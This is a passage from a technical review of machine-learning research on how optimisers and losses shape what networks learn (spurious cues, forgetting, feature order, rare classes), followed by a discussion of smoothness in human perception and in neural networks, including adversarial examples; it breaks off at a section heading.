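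In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed that how much of the variation in a network's representations a feature accounts for can be a poor guide to its role in the network's computation. They trained a four-layer network with 32 yes-or-no inputs to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes". The network learned to output both perfectly on new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

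A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. Someone looking only at that plot could conclude that the network had not learned the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the imbalance but did not remove it. Differences in CKA or class separation between networks trained with different losses are therefore not enough to show that the networks learned different rules.

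### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers often adapt a trained language model to a new task with one of two methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of example answers collected in advance. *Reinforcement learning* samples answers from the model itself, scores them and raises the expected score. An experiment that compares the two methods therefore varies the training data as well as the loss.

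The mathematics separates these two changes. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The expected reward J is then the total probability of a correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction

E[∇log π(y)], averaged over the example answers

Because ∇π = π∇log π, reinforcement learning moves them in the direction

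∇J = J · E[∇log π(y)], averaged over the model's own correct answers

The methods average the same quantity but differ in where the answers come from and in the factor J, which makes reinforcement learning slow when the model is rarely right.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. The model starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows the final probabilities after different kinds of training if the model can adjust each answer's score separately. The last column is the relative entropy of the final probabilities from the starting ones.

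| Training | A | B | C | Shift (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Supervised, examples always give B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Supervised, on the starting model's correct answers | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning by gradient flow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Any mixture of A and B earns the full reward, so the reward does not determine the final probabilities. Gradient flow favours A because A's score rises faster than B's whenever A is already more likely. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers keeps the original ratio of A to B, which gives the smallest possible shift for a model that is always right. In this example, the source of the answers affects the shift much more than the choice between the two losses does.

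A smaller shift might help a model retain earlier skills, because it uses the same weights for many tasks. But an example with one question cannot show how much a real model forgets. To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment needs a third group of models that receive supervised training on their own correct answers. It should also compare forgetting between models with equal scores on the new task, since a model that has learned less may have changed less. Some forms of reinforcement learning add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a fair comparison would apply that penalty to all three groups or to none.

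## Experiments that change the optimiser

Researchers usually compare optimisers by how quickly they lower the loss. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this habit comes from convex problems, where the loss forms a single valley and the optimiser affects only how fast training reaches the bottom. A network's loss has many valleys, so different optimisers can settle in different ones and produce different kinds of solution. They propose designing optimisers to give networks desired properties, such as sparse weights or less forgetting, even if this slows training.

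The contrast with convex problems is overstated, because the optimiser can affect the solution whenever there is more than one global minimiser. The loss in the two-weight example is convex, but its minimisers form a line, and the three optimisers stopped at different points along it.

Pascanu and colleagues also distinguish the functions a network can express from those training can reach. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But gradient-based training may never find the weights for some computations, because the path to those weights may cross regions where the gradient almost vanishes.

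### Building a preference into the optimiser

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix, called a *preconditioner*, before taking a step. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it rescales each weight's gradient separately. The optimiser Shampoo also uses off-diagonal entries, which can account for how a change in one weight affects another weight's gradient.

Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½eᵀHe, where e contains the errors in two weights and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If only the first weight is wrong (e = (1, 0)), the gradient is He = (1, 0.9). Gradient descent then moves the second weight, which was already correct, almost as far as the first, and later has to move it back. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ gives (1, 0), which changes only the first weight. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that the unnecessary movement spreads representations over more dimensions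 than they need and disrupts what the network learned earlier.

One experiment compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam with separate weight decay) and Shampoo by training small networks on three versions of MNIST, one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. Each optimiser was tuned separately, and in each of 10 runs all three started from the same weights. Shampoo gave the best average performance across the three tasks after the third was learned. In networks with 100 hidden units, it also produced representations that occupied fewer dimensions.

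In another experiment, networks were trained for one pass on the digits 0 and 1, then for one pass on 2 and 3, and so on. Afterwards, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair. The one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and it still did better than Adam when Adam's step size was lowered. These results show that the optimiser affects forgetting in small networks. Whether compact representations cause the reduced forgetting remains unclear, because Shampoo could produce each separately.

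An optimiser can also favour sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. Powerpropagation, a 2021 method, replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), for some α above 1, and trains φ. Pascanu and colleagues note that the optimiser can instead multiply each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, which leaves the network unchanged. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and developers can remove them after training.

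In the earlier example, each weight was a square, which corresponds to α = 2 and β = 1, and the trained model almost ignored the first feature. Pascanu and colleagues call the two methods' dynamics identical, but they match exactly only for infinitely small steps. When θ = φ², a finite step in φ changes θ by an extra (Δφ)².

Given this equivalence, Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that one could change the network's formula instead of the optimiser. They accept that either can work. But someone adapting a large pretrained model usually cannot redesign it, though they can choose a different optimiser for fine-tuning.

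### Learning features in order or together

Gradient descent and Muon can learn the same features in a different order. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain the difference with two-layer linear networks. Suppose that a network has to learn two independent features with strengths 4 and 1. It represents each by a product uv of two weights, with the loss ½(s − uv)² for a feature of strength s. If u and v start equal, gradient flow changes the product a = uv at the rate

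da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows like e^(2st), so the stronger feature grows much faster. If every weight starts at 0.01, the strong feature's product reaches 3.98 at time 2 and the weak feature's only about 0.005, so for a while the network has learned the strong feature but almost nothing of the weak one.

Spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, moves the weights for both features at the same speed. Both products are then about t², so the weak feature is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 2. Dragutinović and colleagues say that gradient descent has a *simplicity bias*, because it builds up the solution one component at a time, and that Muon lacks this bias. They also prove that when a simplified transformer starts from small weights, gradient flow learns its attention heads one at a time, while spectral descent learns them all together.

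Adam can also learn features that gradient descent neglects. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied data that a straight boundary can separate but a bent one separates with a wider margin. In a version without noise, one class lies at (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the other at (−5, 0). The line x₁ = 0 separates the classes and is 3 from the nearest points. The bent boundary 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0 is about 4.5 from every point, but the network has to use both coordinates to learn it.

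For a noisy version, Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient flow makes every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network point along the first coordinate, which gives the straight boundary. Under sign descent, the units with positive output weights settle in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives a bent boundary. A unit that points slightly upwards responds a little more to the upper cluster, so its gradient has a small vertical part. Gradient flow turns the unit towards the horizontal because the gradient is closer to horizontal than the unit is. Sign descent makes the vertical and horizontal parts of the update equal in size, however small the vertical part of the gradient is, so it turns the unit towards (1, 1).

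The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the network's score. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and cross-entropy loss, gradient descent still produced a nearly straight boundary and Adam a bent one. Accuracy on ordinary test data was only 0.32 percentage points higher with Adam.

### Spurious cues

A *spurious cue* predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings, like the grass behind the cows. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on several datasets with such cues. One contained MNIST digits with a coloured patch in the corner, red for the digit 0 and green for 1 and 2. They swapped the colours in the test images. In another, each image had a 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or lorry. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95% of the training images.

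The other comparisons used artificial yes-or-no inputs and four standard benchmarks. Waterbirds has birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA has faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and negation words often occur with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of race, gender or religion.

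For most of these datasets, the table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the network handles worst.

| Test | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST with swapped patches, accuracy | 66.6 | 86 |
| Digits above vehicles, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| The same networks with a refitted last layer, worst group | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Artificial inputs, accuracy | 89.6 | 97.9 |
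| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 43.7 | 69.6 |

In the vehicle experiment, both optimisers produced networks that relied heavily on the digit. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data raised the worst-group accuracy of the SGD-trained network from 0.8% to 71.0%. Its representation already contained much of the information about the vehicle, even though the original output layer hardly used it. The Adam-trained network's representation contained more of this information.

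On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are smaller than the spread across four runs. The larger gaps on the two language benchmarks are harder to attribute to chance, but tuning may explain part of them, because Vasudeva and colleagues tried two step sizes for Adam and only one for SGD. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy across the groups was also 10.7 points lower, so SGD may simply have learned the task less well.

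The experiment with artificial inputs was better controlled. The label depended on eight inputs, and a ninth matched it 90% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues searched for a good step size for each optimiser, compared the networks at similar training losses and averaged over five seeds. Networks trained with Adam learned to use the ninth input early and then largely stopped using it, whereas networks trained with SGD kept using it. However, the gap in test accuracy depended on the starting weights. It was 8.3 points with those used for the main result, but between 1.7 and 3.1 points with three alternatives, including PyTorch's default.

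### When SGD relies less on the cue

Dragutinović and colleagues found a case in which SGD did better than both Adam and Muon. They added a single bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the training images from either the handwriting or the pixel. To see which one a network used, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the previous digit's position.

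The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. At the end of training, when the pixel and the handwriting indicated different classes, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still favoured the handwriting after 100 passes through the data.

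The tasks differ in how strong the cue is, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Vasudeva and colleagues' results. Dragutinović and colleagues varied the pixel's brightness and found that Muon overtook SGD once the pixel was bright enough. The linear theory suggests that this happens because gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, and doubling the pixel's brightness doubles its strength as a feature. SGD therefore learns the pixel before the handwriting only when the pixel is bright enough. Muon learns both together, which helps when the pixel would otherwise dominate but hurts when SGD would have learned it later.

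The stopping points differ too. Vasudeva and colleagues stopped their MNIST runs when the training loss reached 0.005, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues compared the best accuracy each optimiser reached at any time on images without the pixel. An optimiser can score well on that comparison even if it reaches a good solution and then leaves it. The comparison also requires test images without the cue, which a developer unaware of the cue would not have. The results at the end of training are therefore stronger evidence that the optimisers settle on different features.

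Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best step size for each optimiser separately, so tuning does not obviously explain the reversal. But they list a weight decay of 0.1 only for the weights trained by Muon, and this difference may have contributed to Muon's bias towards the pixel. The theory also needs a way to measure a feature's strength before training. Brightness works for a single pixel, but nobody has an equally simple measure for the background of a photograph or the tone of a comment.

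### Rare classes

Learning features at the same speed helps with rare classes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that, on data with a few very common classes and many rare ones, Muon learns the rare classes better than Adam. The paper also analyses a one-layer associative memory model.

Suppose that such a model has to link an input vector kᵢ to an output vector vᵢ for each class, and that its first gradient step is proportional to

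Σ pᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the frequency of class i. Let there be two classes, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and perpendicular vectors of length 1. The singular values of this sum are then 0.9 and 0.1, so gradient descent initially learns the common class nine times as fast. Muon sets both singular values to 1 and learns the classes equally fast.

Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry, so it depends on how the vectors lie relative to the coordinate axes. If they lie along the axes, the matrix has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Taking signs turns both diagonal entries into 1, so the step updates both classes equally. If instead k₁ = v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and k₂ = v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, and taking signs turns every entry into 1. The result equals 2v₁k₁ᵀ, so the model learns the common class from this step and nothing about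 the rare one.

The same paper proves that, in the one-layer model, Muon learns the classes evenly whatever their vectors are, while Adam's errors can differ greatly between classes for some choices of vectors. Two networks that represent the same classes in rotated coordinates could therefore learn them at different speeds under Adam but not under ideal Muon.

### Structure shared across tasks

Equal speed can also prevent a network from finding an abstraction that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network had to produce the same four output vectors regardless of domain. Each domain had its own input or output layer, but all the data passed through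 one shared hidden layer.

The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains. SGD and spectral descent both fitted these pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the correct outputs for the other 35 pairs, so it had learned a common representation of the four numbers. The network trained with spectral descent generalised poorly to those 35 pairs, and its hidden layer used many more dimensions than the four the task requires.

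The theory explains this by the number of pairs that each component serves. Under gradient descent, every pair that uses a component contributes to its gradient, so a component used by all the pairs grows faster than one used by a single pair, and the network learns the shared solution. Spectral descent makes the components grow at the same speed, so the outcome depends on other factors, such as the starting weights.

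In a second task, a small transformer with softmax attention had to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence goes 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. A network that has learned how each forward step relates to its reverse should be able to work out −2 from 2.

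The transformer trained with SGD predicted the new sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon predicted the new ones poorly. The same difference appeared with three or four attention heads per layer instead of two, and when the missing step was −1. Presenting the data in a planned order did not help Muon, but imposing an order on how the weights were learned did. This result supports the idea that learning components one at a time helps a network find the common structure.

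All these networks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected Muon to do badly. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so developers cannot simply switch to it to get better abstractions. The result matters for large models mainly because Muon is already used to train them, including DeepSeek's V4.

### Unequal shares of the representation

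The optimiser might also affect how strongly a representation encodes each feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature accounted for more of the variation in the representation, and its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard feature. A feature present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

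Lampinen and colleagues checked that the small share was enough to determine the network's answers about the hard feature. They shifted the representation along the direction associated with one feature at a time. Shifting it along either feature's direction could reverse the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. A smaller shift was enough for the hard feature, because its two answers lay closer together in the representation.

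In ordinary training, SGD, Adam and several other optimisers all gave the easy feature a much larger share. The choice of optimiser mattered more with *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Once training had converged, SGD and AdaGrad still favoured the easy feature, but with most of the other optimisers, including Adam, the gap disappeared or reversed at moderate or high dropout rates.

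The qualitative difference between Adam and SGD appeared only at the end of training. When the networks answered 90–95% of the test questions about the hard feature correctly, the easy feature still dominated with every optimiser. In transformers trained with dropout on more complex sequence tasks, the preference for easy features stayed fairly consistent even at convergence, so the reversal may be uncommon in larger networks.

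In Sharon and Dar's 2024 image classifiers, the first layer partly returned to its untrained state when trained with Adam but not with SGD. This return also came late in training.

### Language models with equal loss

Developers often use a language model's pretraining loss to predict how well it will do on other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues showed that this prediction can fail. They trained models on simplified datasets until the loss was as low as the data allowed. Models with the same pretraining loss performed differently on other tasks depending on how long they had trained, how large they were and which training algorithm they had used.

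Flatness predicted these differences, which the loss could not do. A solution is flat if small changes in the weights barely raise the loss, and the flatter models did better on the new tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that the noise from small batches biases SGD towards flatter solutions. This bias is related to the gradient penalty that Smith and colleagues derived.

The result is compatible with the theorem that models with equal outputs have the same last representation up to a gauge. A gauge can shrink a direction that a new task needs, and a classifier may then make little use of that direction. Models of different sizes can also differ by more than a gauge, and the theorem does not cover earlier layers, which fine-tuning can use.

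Only one of the three changes involved the training algorithm, and the datasets were far simpler than ordinary text. Dragutinović and colleagues cite a later comparison on a real language model, in which Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that GPT-2 memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. This finding does not directly test the 2022 result, because memorising text is different from doing well on new tasks.

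### Two networks that draw the same picture

Networks can also have the same output but very different internal organisation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the site randomly changed the networks that produced them. The researchers then trained others with SGD to reproduce the same pictures.

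Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so one can display it as an image. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, the hidden units had an orderly structure, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the SGD network, the units looked disorganised, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganised structure a *fractured entangled representation*. They suggest that the same problem may limit generalisation and further learning in large models.

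The comparison shows that matching an output exactly does not guarantee an orderly representation. But it is weak evidence about SGD in general, because much more than the optimiser differed. The Picbreeder network developed through a series of earlier images that people chose to keep, and it never had the skull as a target. People might have favoured networks in which small changes produced interesting variations, since these gave them more to choose from. One could isolate the search method by running an evolutionary search with the finished skull as its target, or by training a network with SGD on the earlier images in their original order.

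The task also did not favour a separate representation of the mouth. SGD trained the network on a single picture, so any network that reproduced the pixels had a perfect loss, however it represented the mouth. With pictures of open and closed mouths, an orderly representation could have helped lower the loss. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment with seven domains, many pairs shared one structure, and SGD found it.

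A network might represent the mouth as a direction across many units, which looking at one unit or changing one weight would not reveal. The Picbreeder pictures are also a small selection from a large archive, and the networks that produce the others might be less orderly.

### Isolating the optimiser's effect

To attribute a difference to the optimiser, researchers need to compare networks at the same training loss. They should compare them at several losses, including after convergence, because Lampinen and colleagues' results with dropout changed late in training. The architecture, data and weight decay should stay the same unless the experiment is about them.

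Researchers should also search over step sizes separately for each optimiser, with equal effort, and choose the settings on data that resembles the training set. In their four benchmark comparisons, Vasudeva and colleagues chose the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they partly selected for the property they wanted to compare. This is a reasonable way to find the most robust model each optimiser can produce, but it gives less evidence about which solutions the optimiser favours by default.

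Pascanu and colleagues started the optimisers from the same weights, which removes one source of random variation. Repeating the comparison with many seeds shows how much variation remains. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 1.5-point gap on Waterbirds would take about 13 runs per optimiser to reach twice its standard error, and the gap of about half a point on CelebA would take more than 200.

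Finally, researchers have to test both behaviour and representations. In the vehicle experiment, researchers who measured only worst-group accuracy would have missed most of what the networks had learned about cars and lorries, while those who measured only the representations would not have known that the networks mostly followed the digit. Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment with artificial inputs comes closest to meeting all these requirements, but its networks had layers of only 20 units.

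## Measurements of smoothness in human perception and in networks

Maxwell's claim, in his reply to Wentworth, that deep networks are less biased towards smoothness than human perception can mean at least three things, because "smooth" can describe different properties of a function f:

- *Low sensitivity* means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The usual measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs.
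- *Low curvature* means that the slope barely changes between nearby inputs, so f is close to linear around each of them.
- *Little high-frequency content* means that, when one writes f as a sum of waves, the rapidly oscillating waves have small amplitudes.

A function can be smooth by one of these measures but not by another. The wave A sin(kx) has a maximum slope of Ak and a maximum second derivative of Ak². With A = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the slope never exceeds 1, but the second derivative reaches 1,000. The function 100x has no curvature but a slope of 100. The function 100 sin(x) has a low frequency, but its slope also reaches 100.

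### Smoothness as an assumption of human vision

Many different scenes can produce the same image, so a visual system has to assume something about scenes in order to choose between them. Poggio, Torre and Koch (1985), in *Computational Vision and Regularization Theory*, proposed that early vision solves this problem by *regularisation*. Let y be the image data, z the property of the scene to recover, such as the depth at each point, and A the process that turns z into y. The best estimate is then the z that minimises

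‖Az − y‖² + λ‖Pz‖²

where Pz might contain the differences in depth between neighbouring points. The penalty selects a smooth surface from all those that fit, much as weight decay selects one setting of the weights.

The penalty also makes the estimate of the scene less sensitive to measurement error. Suppose A shrinks one component of the scene to 1% of its size. Inverting A would magnify any measurement error in that component 100 times. If P leaves the component unchanged and λ = 0.01, the factor falls to 0.01/(0.01² + 0.01), or about 1. This is a theory of how vision could work, not a measurement of how people see. Real scenes also have edges where the depth jumps, and a uniform preference for smooth surfaces would blur them.

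Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts*, compared a related assumption with what people see. Their model observer assumes that slow motion is more common than fast motion. In the simplest version, an observer who measures a velocity v with noise σ, and whose prior has a spread of s around zero, estimates

v / (1 + σ²/s²)

The estimate is 80% of v if the noise is half the spread, and 50% if the two are equal. Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, so the model correctly predicts that faint patterns appear to move more slowly. It also explains why a thin rhombus seems to move in a different direction when its contrast is low. These results are good evidence for a prior, but one that favours slow motion, which is not quite any of the three kinds of smoothness.

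*The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which people saw part of a curve and were asked to continue it. The researchers then inferred which *Gaussian process* would make similar continuations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at any two points tend to agree. When choosing between curves fitted to the same points, people tended to favour smooth ones. But they could also continue a sawtooth pattern, including its corners, which the standard smooth kernels failed to do. People therefore seem to prefer smooth curves but readily give up smoothness when the data show another pattern.

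### Straight videos and the decay of variance

Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli (2019) measured curvature more directly in *Perceptual Straightening of Natural Videos*. They showed people pairs of frames from short video clips and recorded how well they could tell the frames apart. Frames that are further apart in a person's internal representation should be easier to distinguish, so the researchers could infer the path that a clip traces through that representation. If vₜ is the step from one frame to the next, the path bends at each frame by an angle θ with

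cos θ = vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖)

Natural video clips followed much straighter paths in people's perception than in raw pixels. A straight path is easier to extrapolate, so this could help people predict what they will see next.

Human perception is a curved function of the pixels, and its curvature suits natural motion. The researchers also showed artificial clips that faded from one frame to another. These clips follow a straight line in pixel space, but their paths were curved in perception. A linear function would have kept them straight, and it could not generally have straightened the paths of natural clips.

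The best evidence on sensitivity comes from mice. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Geometry of Population Responses in Visual Cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed 2,800 natural images. They split the responses into principal components, ordered by the variance each explains. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n.

A short calculation shows why this rate matters. Suppose that the stimuli vary along a ring, like the directions of a moving pattern, and that the component of the response with frequency k has variance k^(−α). Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by k, so the average squared slope of the whole response is proportional to

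Σ k² · k^(−α)

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. If the stimuli vary in d dimensions, the threshold is 1 + 2/d, by the same argument. Below the threshold, arbitrarily small changes in the stimulus would cause disproportionately large changes in the response. Natural images vary in many dimensions, so their threshold is just above 1, close to the measured exponent. When Stringer and colleagues used simpler sets of images with fewer dimensions, the variance fell faster, as the theory requires.

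The mouse cortex therefore seems to encode about as much fine detail as it can without losing smoothness. This is evidence of a limit on sensitivity, but little evidence of a strong preference for smooth responses. The data also come from mice rather than humans, and a finite recording cannot establish how an infinite sum would behave.

Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, applied a similar measure to the hidden layers of a network. They found that high accuracy on new inputs required the variance to fall relatively fast. But they trained the network with local errors instead of one loss at the output, so their exponents can't be used to compare mice fairly with ordinary networks.

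### Small changes that add up

Evidence that networks lack smoothness began with adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to find imperceptible changes that made networks misclassify images they had classified correctly. Many *kernel methods*, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, assume that inputs very close to a correctly classified example belong to the same class and will get the same answer. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks violate this assumption. They described the adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find.

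Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such pockets arise because the network's function is close to linear, not because it is wildly curved. A linear model computes a score w·x. If an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε, the score rises most when every input changes by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

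For example, a logistic classifier might have weights of size 0.02 and receive an image with 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. If each value changes by 0.01 and the changes are aligned to lower the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, enough to lower the probability of a class from 73% to 27%. If the signs are random, the 10,000 contributions of ±0.0002 mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, which lowers a probability of 73.1% to 72.7%. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the random one only with its square root. A model can therefore be very stable under random noise even though small aligned changes easily alter its classifications.

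Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack on nonlinear networks, the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes each input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In their example image, changes no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the GoogLeNet image classifier's answer. The attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, although the changes were a quarter of the full pixel range.

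The loss can reduce this sensitivity. Adding adversarial examples to the training loss cut one type of network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise instead left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, which fits the calculation above. For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, training on the worst possible changes amounts to minimising

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x))

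where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. In the example, ε‖w‖₁ is 2, so the classifier has to separate the classes by a score of more than 2 to stay correct under attack.

The optimiser also affects how large a change per pixel a linear classifier can withstand. The limit is |w·x|/‖w‖₁. Coordinate descent maximises this quantity for the training example where it is smallest, because it finds the largest margin in the ℓ1 norm. With the single training example (1, 2), its classifier withstands changes of up to 2 per input, compared with 1.67 for gradient descent and 1.5 for sign descent. If the change is measured by its Euclidean length instead, gradient descent gives the most robust classifier, so a bias towards smoothness under one measure of distance can reduce robustness under another.

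### Random networks that are steep and nearly flat

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved that high sensitivity and low curvature occur together in networks with random weights.

The starting point is a random linear function, f(x) = w·x, of an input with d dimensions. A random direction w is nearly perpendicular to any fixed x, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The shortest change to x that flips the sign of f has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. With 10,000 dimensions, this change is about 1% of the length of the input.

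The proof shows that a random ReLU network behaves in almost the same way. It has two parts:

- *The slope is large compared with the output.* For inputs of length √d, the output is at most a constant and the gradient is at least a constant, whatever d is. (The constants depend on the number of layers.) If the function were exactly linear, a change of constant length would then be enough to flip the sign.
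- *The slope stays nearly the same throughout that distance.* Moving the input changes the gradient only by switching some ReLU units on or off. Bartlett and colleagues write the total change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer, and prove that each term is small everywhere in a ball around x.

The second part is harder because it has to hold at infinitely many points. The proof establishes the result on a fine grid of points and shows that little can change between them. The number of grid points grows with the dimension of the space, so the proof places the grid in the narrowest layer the signal has passed through.

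Together these facts mean that, with high probability, a step of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d along the gradient flips the sign of the network's output. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, none vastly wider than another. If the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

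### Whether training preserves the linearity

The theorem does not cover trained networks, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation with an exact method. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the method finds every linear piece along the line from an image to its adversarial version. These lines crossed many pieces, and the networks were unusually nonlinear in the adversarial directions. Networks trained to resist attacks behaved more linearly than ordinarily trained ones.

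These results count against the simplest form of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear piece. The number of pieces alone is weak evidence, because a line can cross a thousand pieces whose slopes hardly differ, as happens in random ReLU networks. Stronger evidence comes from the unusual nonlinearity of the adversarial directions and from later work on attacks. Methods that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time succeed more often than the one-step method, but they would have no advantage on an exactly linear function.

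*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) studied very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained by gradient flow becomes a kernel method whose kernel depends only on the architecture. Adversarial changes to inputs calculated from this kernel also fooled the corresponding trained networks. A kernel method can be as easy to fool as a deep network if its kernel comes from a network, although Szegedy and colleagues had contrasted the two kinds of model.

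### Low frequencies first

Networks are biased towards smoothness in the third sense. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained ReLU networks to fit sums of sine waves. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

Very wide networks trained by gradient flow on the squared error learn low frequencies first because the error at each frequency shrinks like e^(−λt), and λ is smaller for higher frequencies. Suppose λ is 1/k² for frequency k. At time 5, less than 1% of the error remains for k = 1, but 95% remains for k = 10. If training stops there, the network has learned a smooth approximation.

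This bias depends on the activation function as well as on gradient descent. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, cites earlier work showing that ReLU units are critical to the simplicity bias of typical networks, and learns other activation functions to strengthen or weaken it for a given dataset. Networks with this bias learn low frequencies first, but they can still fit high frequencies if they train for long enough.

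Frequency bias is compatible with adversarial examples, because a function can oscillate slowly across the data and still be sensitive to small perturbations. One example is sin(w·x) with the same 10,000 weights of size 0.02. A single pixel would have to change by 314 to move the function through one cycle, and pixels only range from 0 to 1. For two images of independent random pixels, w·x typically differs by about 0.8, or an eighth of a cycle, so a plot of the function over such images would show a gentle slope. Yet changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that increases w·x, shifts w·x by 2, almost a third of a cycle.

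The data hardly vary in the worst direction, so fitting them requires the function to be steep there but not to oscillate. A bias towards low frequencies rules out rapid oscillations between training examples, but not this steepness.

### How large a smooth network has to be

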